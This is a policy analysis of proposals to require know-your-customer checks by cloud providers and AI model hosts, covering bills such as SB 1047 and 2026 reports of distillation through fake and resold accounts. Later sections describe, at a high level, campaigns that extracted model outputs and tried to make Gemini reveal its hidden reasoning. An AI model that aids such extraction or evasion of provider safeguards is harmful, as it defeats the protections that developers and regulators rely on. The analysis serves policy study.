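Neither author had an obvious commercial stake. Egan was at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They expected costs to be low, but this depends on few customers being above the threshold. The comparison with banking suggests that wide coverage could be expensive. They cited an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

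### The House Select Committee's recommendation

In December 2023 the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also called for checks on cloud customers. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), an annotated edition of parts of the committee's report, reproduces the passage. The committee wanted Congress to require Commerce to write a rule against supplying foreign adversaries with advanced cloud computing above some threshold, and against giving them remote access to export-controlled technology. US cloud companies would have to adopt KYC requirements and report any "foreign adversary company" that rented more than a set amount of computing.

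The threshold applies to the reports but not to the KYC requirement. Read literally, the recommendation would require a cloud company to apply KYC checks to all its customers, including Americans who rent a single server to host a website. The committee probably meant something narrower, but the recommendation does not specify which customers to check, what to ask them or how long to keep the answers.

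It also calls for companies to report rentals that the same paragraph would largely prohibit. The reports could still help Commerce enforce the ban, for example by revealing a customer approaching the limit. But a cloud company that had already exceeded the limit would be reporting its own violation.

Tim Fist, then a fellow at CNAS, read the recommendation as a plan to identify customers who use large amounts of AI computing and block the Chinese ones. He called this balanced in his comments for CNAS, but worried that the controls might later expand to all Chinese users, which could reduce American leverage and speed up China's development of competing chips. This concern is close to Egan and Heim's objection to a blanket ban, and Fist had given them feedback on their paper.

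The committee and the two researchers used the same terms for different policies. Egan and Heim would let most Chinese customers keep renting from cloud companies and would monitor the large ones. The committee, whose job was to respond to China, mainly wanted customer checks so that cloud companies could refuse service.

### People who use a finished model

Microsoft's *Governing AI* proposed checks on the users of models in May 2023, several months before Egan and Heim's paper. It called for "KY3C", which extends the banking principle of "know your customer" to a company's cloud and content as well. "Know your cloud" would require developers of powerful models to use data centers licensed by the government. "Know your content" would require labels telling people when content is AI-generated.

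"Know your customer" comes closest to a KYC duty on the model host. According to the foreword, the company with a direct relationship to the customer should know who is accessing the model in some situations, such as sensitive uses. That company could be the model's developer, an application provider or the cloud company that runs the model.

A later passage of the Microsoft blueprint makes the cloud company responsible for knowing the customer, but says that who should collect and keep which data still has to be worked out. If Batu's staff use an application that another company has built on GPT-4, and Microsoft hosts the model, the foreword would require the application's maker to know Batu, while the later passage would require Microsoft to. The difference matters in practice because Microsoft may never have dealt with Batu.

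The blueprint also proposes a check on customers who train models. Data center operators might tell a regulator when a customer's computing use reaches the scale of a large training run, and the regulator would investigate further. Microsoft therefore saw a use for both kinds of check but gave much less detail on either than Egan and Heim gave on theirs.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented KY3C to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he wrote that it "might be appropriate" to require cloud companies that run highly capable models to know who uses them, at least for high-risk or sensitive uses. Depending on the situation, he wrote, the same requirement might also be appropriate for developers and for operators of highly sensitive applications.

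He was firmer about the cloud business. An AI data center would need a license with a KYC requirement, so that its operator did not unknowingly run AI applications for criminals.

Smith may have had something less than a full bank-style check in mind. He pointed to the way cloud companies already use digital clues and machine learning to find and disable suspected hackers' accounts, which does not require identity documents. He accepted that the proposal needed more thought about privacy and free expression, and argued that focusing on the riskiest uses would make the balance easier to strike.

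Microsoft had several commercial interests at stake. It had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, hosted the finished model, and sold API access to it through Azure. A KYC duty would have added to its costs, but requiring developers of powerful models to use licensed data centers would also have favored companies that could easily obtain a license, surely including Microsoft. Microsoft did say that developers should be able to qualify with their own data centers.

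Microsoft's support carried weight. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said his conversations with industry leaders like Smith had encouraged him, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-154*. Egan and Heim cited Microsoft's position as a sign of goodwill in the industry. They also warned that the government would need outside experts to keep the companies from capturing their regulator.

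### Access according to the model's risk

Microsoft would have applied its customer checks mainly to sensitive uses. Another approach is to decide who may use a model according to how dangerous the model is. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that developers assess each frontier model and place it in one of four groups:

- a model with no severe risks, which needs no extra restrictions under frontier AI rules
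- a model with no known severe risks but much uncertainty, which needs careful monitoring
- a model with some severe risks and some safe uses, which needs strong safeguards
- a model with severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce, which the developer should not release

The paper discusses customer checks only for the third group. Its example is an assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which changes would let a pathogen escape a vaccine. The safeguards "may include" know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for outside users, along with limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications and close monitoring. The paper does not say what a developer would ask its users or whether the developer would report any of them. It supports KYC for some models but does not propose verifying every API customer.

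Anderljung and colleagues included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These companies would have had to follow such rules, but they might also have gained if the rules kept smaller rivals out. The paper lists industry influence over regulators and concentration of power among the risks of its own proposal. It also says that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every claim.

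In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed combining checks on computing with limits on who may use a model. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), available in full on AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that are either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing for AI would report large purchases and heavy use, and would make sure that their customers, particularly foreign ones, were "known and vetted".

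Developers would need a license before releasing a frontier model, and the license could limit who gets the model. A low-risk model might be released for anyone to download, while a riskier one could be restricted to "vetted customers or limited public use". Many models would presumably be released without any vetting of users. The framework's only reference to verifying users is the phrase "vetted customers". It does not specify whether the developer or the government would do the vetting, or whether customers would have to prove their identity, their purpose or both.

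The framework was only a proposal, although AGORA's entry marks it as enacted, and a Senate bill did not follow until December 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, quotes Romney's hope that the framework would be a starting point for discussion. The senators wanted to stop foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated criminals from using AI to cause mass harm. They also wanted to protect America's competitive edge, which may help explain why they limited the framework to the most advanced models. They said such models did not exist yet.

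### Why computing came first

Checks on companies that train AI models solve a different problem from checks on people who use them. To prepare for a dangerous model, the government needs to know about a small number of very large training projects, preferably before they finish. A computation threshold is a sensible trigger for reporting, and the useful facts are who owns the company, where its money comes from and how much computing it has ordered. The computing provider mostly has to count chips and file reports.

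Anderljung and colleagues observed that a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to use, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A threshold based on how much computing a customer uses does not address this misuse, because a few answers might be enough to do harm. The duty to verify customers therefore has to depend on the model or the use, as it does in the proposals from Microsoft, the senators and Anderljung's group.

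Knowing a customer's name is also less informative here, because the same request may be harmless from a vaccine laboratory and alarming from someone else, and a criminal can have valid identity documents. The host would need to learn the customer's purpose, monitor what the customer does and close the account if the two don't match, which intrudes on privacy much more than counting chips does.

Neither kind of check helps much if honest customers lose control of the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to cover this risk too, arguing that highly autonomous AI could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use it. The government would at least learn from a report on the training run that the system existed, and a licensing body could then ask for safeguards.

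Some people thought from the start that it was better to regulate how models were used than how they were created. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, testified at the same September 2023 hearing as Smith that governments could regulate a model's use more effectively than its creation, especially internationally, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023), a Washington consulting firm. NVIDIA sold the chips that developers used for training, so rules on use would have been more convenient for it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, warned at the hearing that monitoring all AI activity worldwide would require a dangerous level of surveillance.

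The first detailed plan and the first draft regulation covered computing providers, although Microsoft had earlier suggested checks on users. The most important reason is probably that export controls did not cover rented chips, and Trump's 2021 order had already instructed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers. There were also few large providers, and they already measured their customers' usage.

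The case for checking users' identities rested on the risks that future models might pose. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. It was hard to argue that possible dangers from later models justified making millions of people identify themselves to use a chatbot.

Concern about copying models played little part in the case for customer checks, although an example already existed. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues cited the project as an example of how AI capabilities spread, and noted later research finding that the method fell short of the larger model. They did not propose customer checks as a remedy. The Stanford team would have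 fallen far below Egan and Heim's threshold, and a host that checked customers only for sensitive uses would probably have had no reason to identify them.

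## Bills on cloud and chip customers, 2024 to early 2026

Between 2024 and early 2026, legislators wrote three proposals to require customer checks by statute, but none became law. A president could not have revoked a statute the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered people who rent very large amounts of computing power. In Congress, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which covered foreign customers of cloud companies and chip sellers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote an unnumbered House bill (2026) that covered foreign customers of cloud companies but not those of chip sellers.

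| | SB 1047, as passed | Romney's bill | Gottheimer's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must verify | Operators of clusters that can perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS); sellers of certain export-controlled chips and computers | US IaaS providers |
| Whom | American and foreign customers | Foreign persons | Foreign customers |
| Threshold | Enough computing to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost above $100 million (less for fine-tuning) | None | None |
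| Data | Identity, business purpose, payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses and times of access | Name, IP address, place of use, beneficial ownership, anything Commerce adds | Not specified |
| How long kept | Seven years | Commerce decides | Not specified |
| What they report | Nothing routinely; records go to the state attorney general on request | Customers or transactions that could pose national security risks | Identity of users associated with a "specified foreign entity" |
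| Penalty | Up to $50,000, then $100,000 per violation; $10 million for related violations | Up to $1 million a day | None in the text |

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 mainly set safety rules for companies developing the largest models, but Section 22604 added duties for anyone who rented them computing clusters. Closely following Biden's 2023 order on AI, the bill defined a cluster as machines joined by very fast networking, with a combined capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 11.6 days; at a more realistic 40 percent, it would take about 29 days.

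The operator's duties began when a customer used computing resources that "would be sufficient to train a covered model", but the bill did not say over what period. A cluster a tenth the size would also be sufficient if the customer used it ten times as long, so operators would have had to decide whether to count the size of an order, its length or the total use. Egan and Heim's running total, with warnings at fixed percentages, was a clearer test.

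From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of operations every year, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, some training runs of a size that the bill covered in 2024 would eventually have cost less than the minimum and no longer been covered.

An operator would have had to ask each large customer for its identity and business purpose, and to assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The bill expressly required the operator to validate the answers only when a customer returned for another job of that size. But it described the customer's email address and telephone number as details "used to verify" identity, which suggests some checking at the start. In practice, a provider would surely investigate an unknown customer that wanted $100 million of computing on credit.

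The items on payment, contact details and IP addresses in California's SB 1047 follow Trump's 2021 order almost word for word, and also appear in Commerce's 2024 draft. Commerce's draft covered foreign customers of any size, while SB 1047 covered only very large customers but included Americans. Including Americans suited a bill about dangerous models, since American companies can build them too.

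California's bill also left out some of the main features of Commerce's draft. Operators would not have had to identify a customer's beneficial owners, supervise foreign resellers or report training runs to the government. If Batu Analytics had rented a large enough cluster, the operator would have had to record Batu's name and business purpose but could have ignored the holding company that owns 60 percent of it. The bill added the business purpose requirement. It also would have required operators to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" under the section, presumably including the customer's details, for seven years, compared with two in Commerce's draft.

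The operator also had to be able to shut down a customer's machines promptly. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described this as a power to stop the training of an advanced model. The final text also covered machines running a finished model, which a developer might be using to answer requests from thousands of businesses, but section 22604 did not specify when the operator should shut them down.

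The fines were small compared with the contracts. The $50,000 maximum for a first violation would have been 0.05 percent of a $100 million computing purchase. If a violation caused injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the clause's wording did not limit it to developers. The attorney general could also have sued for damages or a court order.

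In a March 2024 letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the customer checks because of their effect on privacy, and also to the bill's vague language (EFF 2024). The version that passed in August partly addressed the privacy concern. To avoid collecting personal information it would not otherwise hold, an operator could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual's. This would not have helped private individuals, but very few of them rent enough computing to reach the bill's high threshold, so the threshold would probably have protected more people's privacy than the clause.

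The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice among the bill's co-sponsors, and the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among its opponents. Supporters usually replied to complaints about the bill's burden that it would fall on very few. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the best "light-touch" bill anyone was going to get and stressed that it applied only to developers spending these sums and companies renting out very large clusters.

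Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The criticism also applies to the bill's customer checks, which used the same threshold and so would have missed a laboratory training a small biology model. Egan and Heim had acknowledged the same gap in their own scheme.

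Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, officially titled *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025). It kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster but none of the customer provisions, so it does not require companies that rent out computing clusters to identify their customers. Its safety duties fall on developers, who must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents.

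### Romney's bill on foreign customers

In April 2024, Romney's group proposed that companies vet customers who bought or rented large amounts of computing for AI, particularly foreign ones. When the senators turned their framework into a bill, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, they dropped the American customers and the size threshold. Section 5(b)(1) covered every transaction between a foreign person and a provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), so it would have applied to a student in Lyon who rented a server for a few euros a month.

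That section ordered a new under secretary of commerce to issue "required" know-your-customer standards within a year. Section 8(b) then required chip sellers and cloud providers to follow the standards and report on how they did so. The bill did not forbid lighter standards for small customers, but the minimum list applied to everyone.

The list had four items: the customer's name, its IP address if any, where it would use the product, and information on beneficial ownership. All four had counterparts in Commerce's 2024 draft, and the bill's definition of IaaS repeated the draft's language about software that is "not predefined". Unlike the draft, the bill required standards on ownership and retention without giving a number for either.

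Adding chip sellers was the largest change. The place of use is probably the most useful item for them, because a customer in Singapore may order chips for a data center in China. The bill did not expressly require the seller to check again after delivery, so it would not have solved the problem of Batu's holding company moving the servers a month later.

The bill also came closer to the banks' system by requiring standards for "identifying and reporting" customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. Except for abuse involving foreign resellers, Commerce had only asked for comments on such reports. Banks have precise rules on what to report and when, but the senators left the under secretary to set those details for the bill's reports.

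The bill omitted the draft's separate duty to report foreign customers' large training runs. Instead, the owner of a data center capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would have reported the site's location and the owner's name, which would have shown where a frontier model could be trained but not who was training it. The bill also had no special rules for foreign resellers. Its definition of an IaaS provider covered anyone, American or not, who sells "or makes otherwise available" such a service, so a reseller abroad would have had its own duties. Those duties would have been difficult to enforce against a company with no US business.

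The definition of a foreign person left a wider gap, because any company organized under US law counted as a US person, whoever owned it. If Batu had bought through a Delaware subsidiary, the seller would not have had to apply the standards or ask about Batu's owners. The Commerce draft would have covered the subsidiary's account if the subsidiary had even one foreign beneficial owner.

The bill required the under secretary to impose a civil fine of up to $1 million a day on anyone who failed to comply with the customer standards. It allowed a prison sentence, of up to 10 years, only for knowingly deploying a model that the government had prohibited. Under the Commerce draft, a willful violation of the customer rules could also have led to prison.

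### No duty to identify a model's users

Romney's bill regulated developers of frontier models much more strictly than it did cloud companies, but it did not require them to identify their users. Under section 8, a developer would have had to:

- test the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, by methods the under secretary set
- follow federal cybersecurity standards to protect the model's weights
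- run an official evaluation before deploying the model, and send the government the results

The under secretary would then have had up to 90 days to review what the model could produce, and could have prohibited its deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced those risks. A developer whose model passed could have sold API access to anyone, subject to other laws such as sanctions.

The bill defined "deploy" to include selling or providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, which plainly covers an API. The same senators had suggested in their April framework that a license might restrict a risky model to "vetted customers", but the bill's review procedure had no express equivalent. It provided only for prohibiting a model or letting the developer release it. A developer might still have offered to vet its users to win approval for a model that worried the reviewers.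 The under secretary could perhaps have counted that in the developer's favor, although the test concerned the model's outputs rather than its customers.

The customer standards, like the Commerce draft, would probably not have covered developers that sold only API access, because of how IaaS was defined.

SB 1047 similarly would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to guard against misuse. They would also have had to try to ensure that a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed". This clause was about attributing actions to the model and did not create a duty to trace users. The bill did not require developers to know who used their most dangerous models, though some might have decided that reasonable care included this.

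### Objections to the federal approach

Romney's bill had little time to attract opponents. He introduced it on December 19, 2024, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2024). That Congress ended 15 days later, and Romney retired. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records no action after the bill's introduction.

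The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, had already objected to Commerce's version of the same checks. ITIF agreed that foreign hackers should not exploit American servers, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that customers would have to send sensitive information in insecure forms, such as scans of identity documents. ITIF also doubted that this information would help much against hackers, because what defenders need to know depends on the attack. It expected the rules to make American cloud companies less competitive.

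Romney's bill partly addressed the first objection. Its standards had to include privacy protections for customers' personal and proprietary information, and the minimum requirements did not include identity documents, though the under secretary could have added them. The ownership data and risk reports that the bill added might have helped in a case like Batu's, where the purpose is to find out who controls the customer. They would have helped less against a hacker who rents a server for a day under a stolen name.

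The sponsors presented the bill as narrow. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, emphasized that it dealt only with extreme national security risks, and the bill stated that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market. That description was reasonable for developers, since few would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The customer checks were much broader, and a small cloud company would have had the same duties regarding foreign customers as Amazon.

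Supporters knew that the bill would need another sponsor. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. Gottheimer's bill, the next on cloud customers, also focused on foreigners but left out chip sellers and model testing.

### Gottheimer's draft of January 2026

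By January 2026, the argument for checking cloud customers was mostly about China. The draft is dated January 11, the day before the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) told companies to expect more verification of foreign cloud customers as a result.

Gottheimer's bill would require Commerce to make US IaaS providers verify all their foreign customers, whether a customer is training a frontier model or hosting a shop's website. It sets no threshold in operations, dollars or chips. The bill's title refers to rules for determining whether certain foreign entities are using American data centers "to train artificial intelligence models", but the duties it would impose don't mention training.

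If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would have to give its verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Gottheimer borrowed the term from the tax code, where Congress had used it to deny clean-energy tax credits to certain foreign companies. Broadly, it covers Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies, companies they control, and companies on several US government lists. Batu would not qualify merely by being in Singapore, but it almost certainly would if its majority owner were a Chinese company, and the provider would then have to report it even if it only translated manuals.

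The provider would notice this only if it knew who owns Batu, but the draft does not require it to ask. The draft contains no list of data to collect, no ownership threshold, no retention period and no privacy protection, and it does not define what makes one entity "associated" with another. Commerce would have to supply all of this in regulations within 180 days. It could do so quickly by reusing its own 2024 draft, which covers most of these points in detail.

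The duty to verify foreign customers and the concern with "malicious cyber-enabled activities" both go back to Trump's 2021 order, by way of the Commerce draft. Gottheimer's main changes were to what the government does with the information:

- The commerce secretary would have to ban a customer from a specified foreign entity once the government determined that it was using the service for malicious cyber activity. The 2024 draft only allowed the secretary to act.
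- Unlike the draft's restrictions, the ban would not expire after a year, and the secretary would not have to weigh the harm to American companies first.
- Reports would go to intelligence agencies because of who the customer is. Under the 2024 draft, a report to Commerce depended on a large training run.

These changes don't match the title very well. If a Chinese company trained a frontier model on rented American chips and attacked no one, the intelligence agencies would have a record of it, but the company could keep renting. Preventing that would require legislation like the Remote Access Security Act.

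The text shows other signs of being unfinished. It gives the job to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce", although the official who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security is the under secretary for industry and security. It defines IaaS only as "infrastructure as a service", so Commerce would have to decide again whether a model API counts. It has no penalty clause. Commerce might have attached penalties by issuing the regulations under its existing emergency powers, but the draft does not direct it to do so.

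Commerce would also have to report to Congress each year on how customers use cloud services and what percentage of those customers are specified foreign entities with "malicious intent". No provider could work out that percentage from passports and company registers. A separate report, due after a year, would examine whether screening such entities in advance was feasible, which suggests Gottheimer did not assume an identity check would keep them out.

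ITIF's objections to the 2024 draft apply more strongly to the January draft, because it has no privacy safeguards and requires providers to give some customers' details to intelligence agencies. Federal law generally bars cloud companies from disclosing customers' communications or records to the government unless an exception applies. The January draft requires disclosure without amending that law, so providers would have had to work out how to reconcile the two.

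### A voluntary bill in June 2026

Gottheimer addressed that legal problem in a different bill, which he and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced on June 26, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the law on disclosure deterred cloud companies from reporting suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill would let them report it to Commerce voluntarily. Gottheimer argued that companies needed "legal clarity" to do the right thing.

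Moolenaar, however, described a bill closer to the January draft than to a voluntary scheme. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), he said that the bill would require cloud platforms to protect their products "by simply verifying the identity of their users". On June 30, Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also described the bill, which still had no title or number, as a set of know-your-customer rules, in wording that matches the January text. The most likely explanation is that the old draft was still circulating when the sponsors announced the new bill.

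The official record supports Gottheimer's description. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9546, is a bill "to provide for exceptions for notifications" to the government about specified foreign entities. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and the record links it to the sections of federal law that restrict what cloud companies may disclose. Neither the official title nor Gottheimer's account of the bill includes a duty to verify anyone, although his announcement also quotes Moolenaar's statement about verifying users. The bill would reduce the legal risk of reporting a suspicion that Batu worked for a Chinese parent, but a provider that had never asked who owned Batu would have nothing to report.

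The January draft seems never to have been introduced in its original form. The Cloud Security Act will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. The administration made its own rules in November, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described as restricting remote access to advanced US chips and servers.

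## Fake accounts and the policy papers of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were using answers from their models to train competing ones. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fake accounts. Until then, most proposals for customer checks had concerned companies that rent out computing power. The reports gave legislators and think tanks a reason to ask who was buying API access. Even so, the papers that followed mostly recommended that companies share information and that the government punish the copiers.

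### Where the numbers come from

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three companies:

- MiniMax, with over 13 million
- Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, with over 150,000

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the total.

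Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies by comparing internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used the technical details to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

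Several kinds of evidence support the accusation, which makes it fairly credible. But Anthropic published its conclusions without its logs, so outsiders can't check how it grouped the accounts, and a grouping mistake would change both totals. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

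The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy software product could easily exceed in a day. Volume alone would therefore not have exposed a typical account, so Anthropic had to look for similar prompts across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.

Anthropic also did not break down the accounts by type of fraud. Some may have used invented names or stolen cards, and others may have belonged to real people who let someone else use them. An identity check would catch many of the invented names but probably miss the borrowed accounts, so the 24,000 figure doesn't show how many accounts a KYC duty would have stopped.

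Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The senders tried to make Google's Gemini model print its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the figure counts attempts, not what the senders obtained.

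Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any company or country, and noted that they can use "legitimate API access". Some of these customers may have opened accounts under their real names, and verifying their identities would have changed nothing unless Google had grounds to refuse them.

OpenAI made its accusations in a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The company said that most of the adversarial distillation it had observed appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia, and that DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide where its requests came from. The committee and the think tanks that cite the memo quote its descriptions of methods but no total number of accounts or requests. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Deccan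 Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

OpenAI had earlier told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 model used reasoning structures and phrases consistent with its own models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the committee that R1's base model often identified itself as ChatGPT (Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). These resemblances are suggestive, but a model trained on web pages could pick up some of the same patterns from the large amount of ChatGPT text online.

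The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined. In the same month, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation.

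### Resellers and the account the host can see

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Buyers in China can still get access through unauthorized resellers, which control many accounts and charge others to use them.

Suppose a student in Shanghai and an AI developer both pay the same reseller, which passes their requests to the model through its own pool of accounts. The model's host might then see the student's essay and the developer's coding tasks under one name that belongs to neither of them. The host has the details of whoever opened the account, while the reseller has its customers' payment details and can tell who sent each request.

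Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The Select Committee tried to describe this market in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report dated April 16, 2026. One reseller listed Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading Chinese universities as customers. Another claimed more than 20,000 customers. A third said it supplied over 70 smaller resellers and handled more than $1 million of API use a day. The committee took these figures from the resellers' own websites, and resellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate their size.

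The committee also reported that top listings for Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, showed 50,000 transactions. That number comes from an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk and refers to sales, not people. Most of the buyers may simply have wanted a good chatbot.

None of this connects a particular reseller to the campaigns that Anthropic described. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that it had not confirmed whether the model companies knew of each reseller or had traced abuse to it. One reseller advertises "model distillation training" as a use of its service, which is the closest the committee came to a direct link.

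The committee also concluded that one reseller appeared to use accounts tied to American universities. This finding matters more for identity checks, because a real student who lends or sells an account would still pass an ordinary one. The committee relied on published records of accounts opened through two universities' networks, and on its reading of a Chinese phrase on the reseller's website about support from doctoral students in the United States. That evidence is thin, but it is consistent with Anthropic's response to fraudulent accounts. In February, Anthropic strengthened its verification of educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it called the routes that people most often exploited to set up such accounts, though no law required it to do so.

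The committee went beyond its evidence when it concluded that companies answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt sent through these resellers. It based this on the resellers' use of networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, but web traffic is normally encrypted, so a carrier cannot simply read it. However, a reseller can usually read the prompts it forwards, and Chinese law can require it to cooperate with the security services.

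Pooled accounts raise concerns besides copying. In the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers linked to China had sought anonymous access to leading models through such pools.

Even when no reseller is involved, a host can trace a request to an account without knowing who opened it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes such tracing from "full regulatory KYC". Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in certain circumstances. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a zero-retention option. Google's standard retention period is 90 days, or 60 days for certain powerful models in sensitive uses.

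Banks, by comparison, keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. An investigator who discovers a reseller's account three months late might still learn who registered it, but the prompts showing what the reseller's customers did may be gone.

### How much the copying helps

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gained. According to CNAS, a developer can use another company's model to write training examples, show its reasoning, remove bad data or grade answers from a model in training. One exchange may produce a worked solution to a hard programming problem that runs to many pages, or just a grade consisting of a single number.

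CNAS cited an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. By another estimate, DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which it learned from worked examples. CNAS concluded that the copied material would exceed that amount "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies had divided it among themselves.

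The arithmetic doesn't support that. A third of the total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about eight to 21 times the R1 figure. The three campaigns also differed greatly in size. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have contained 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. The same calculation gives MiniMax at least 120 billion, so the multiple is much larger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, the company CNAS chose as its benchmark.

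Properly measuring the benefit of distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS explained that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' models nor their data, and that such an experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models do better on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but this might be because of distillation or only because their developers concentrated on commercially useful skills.

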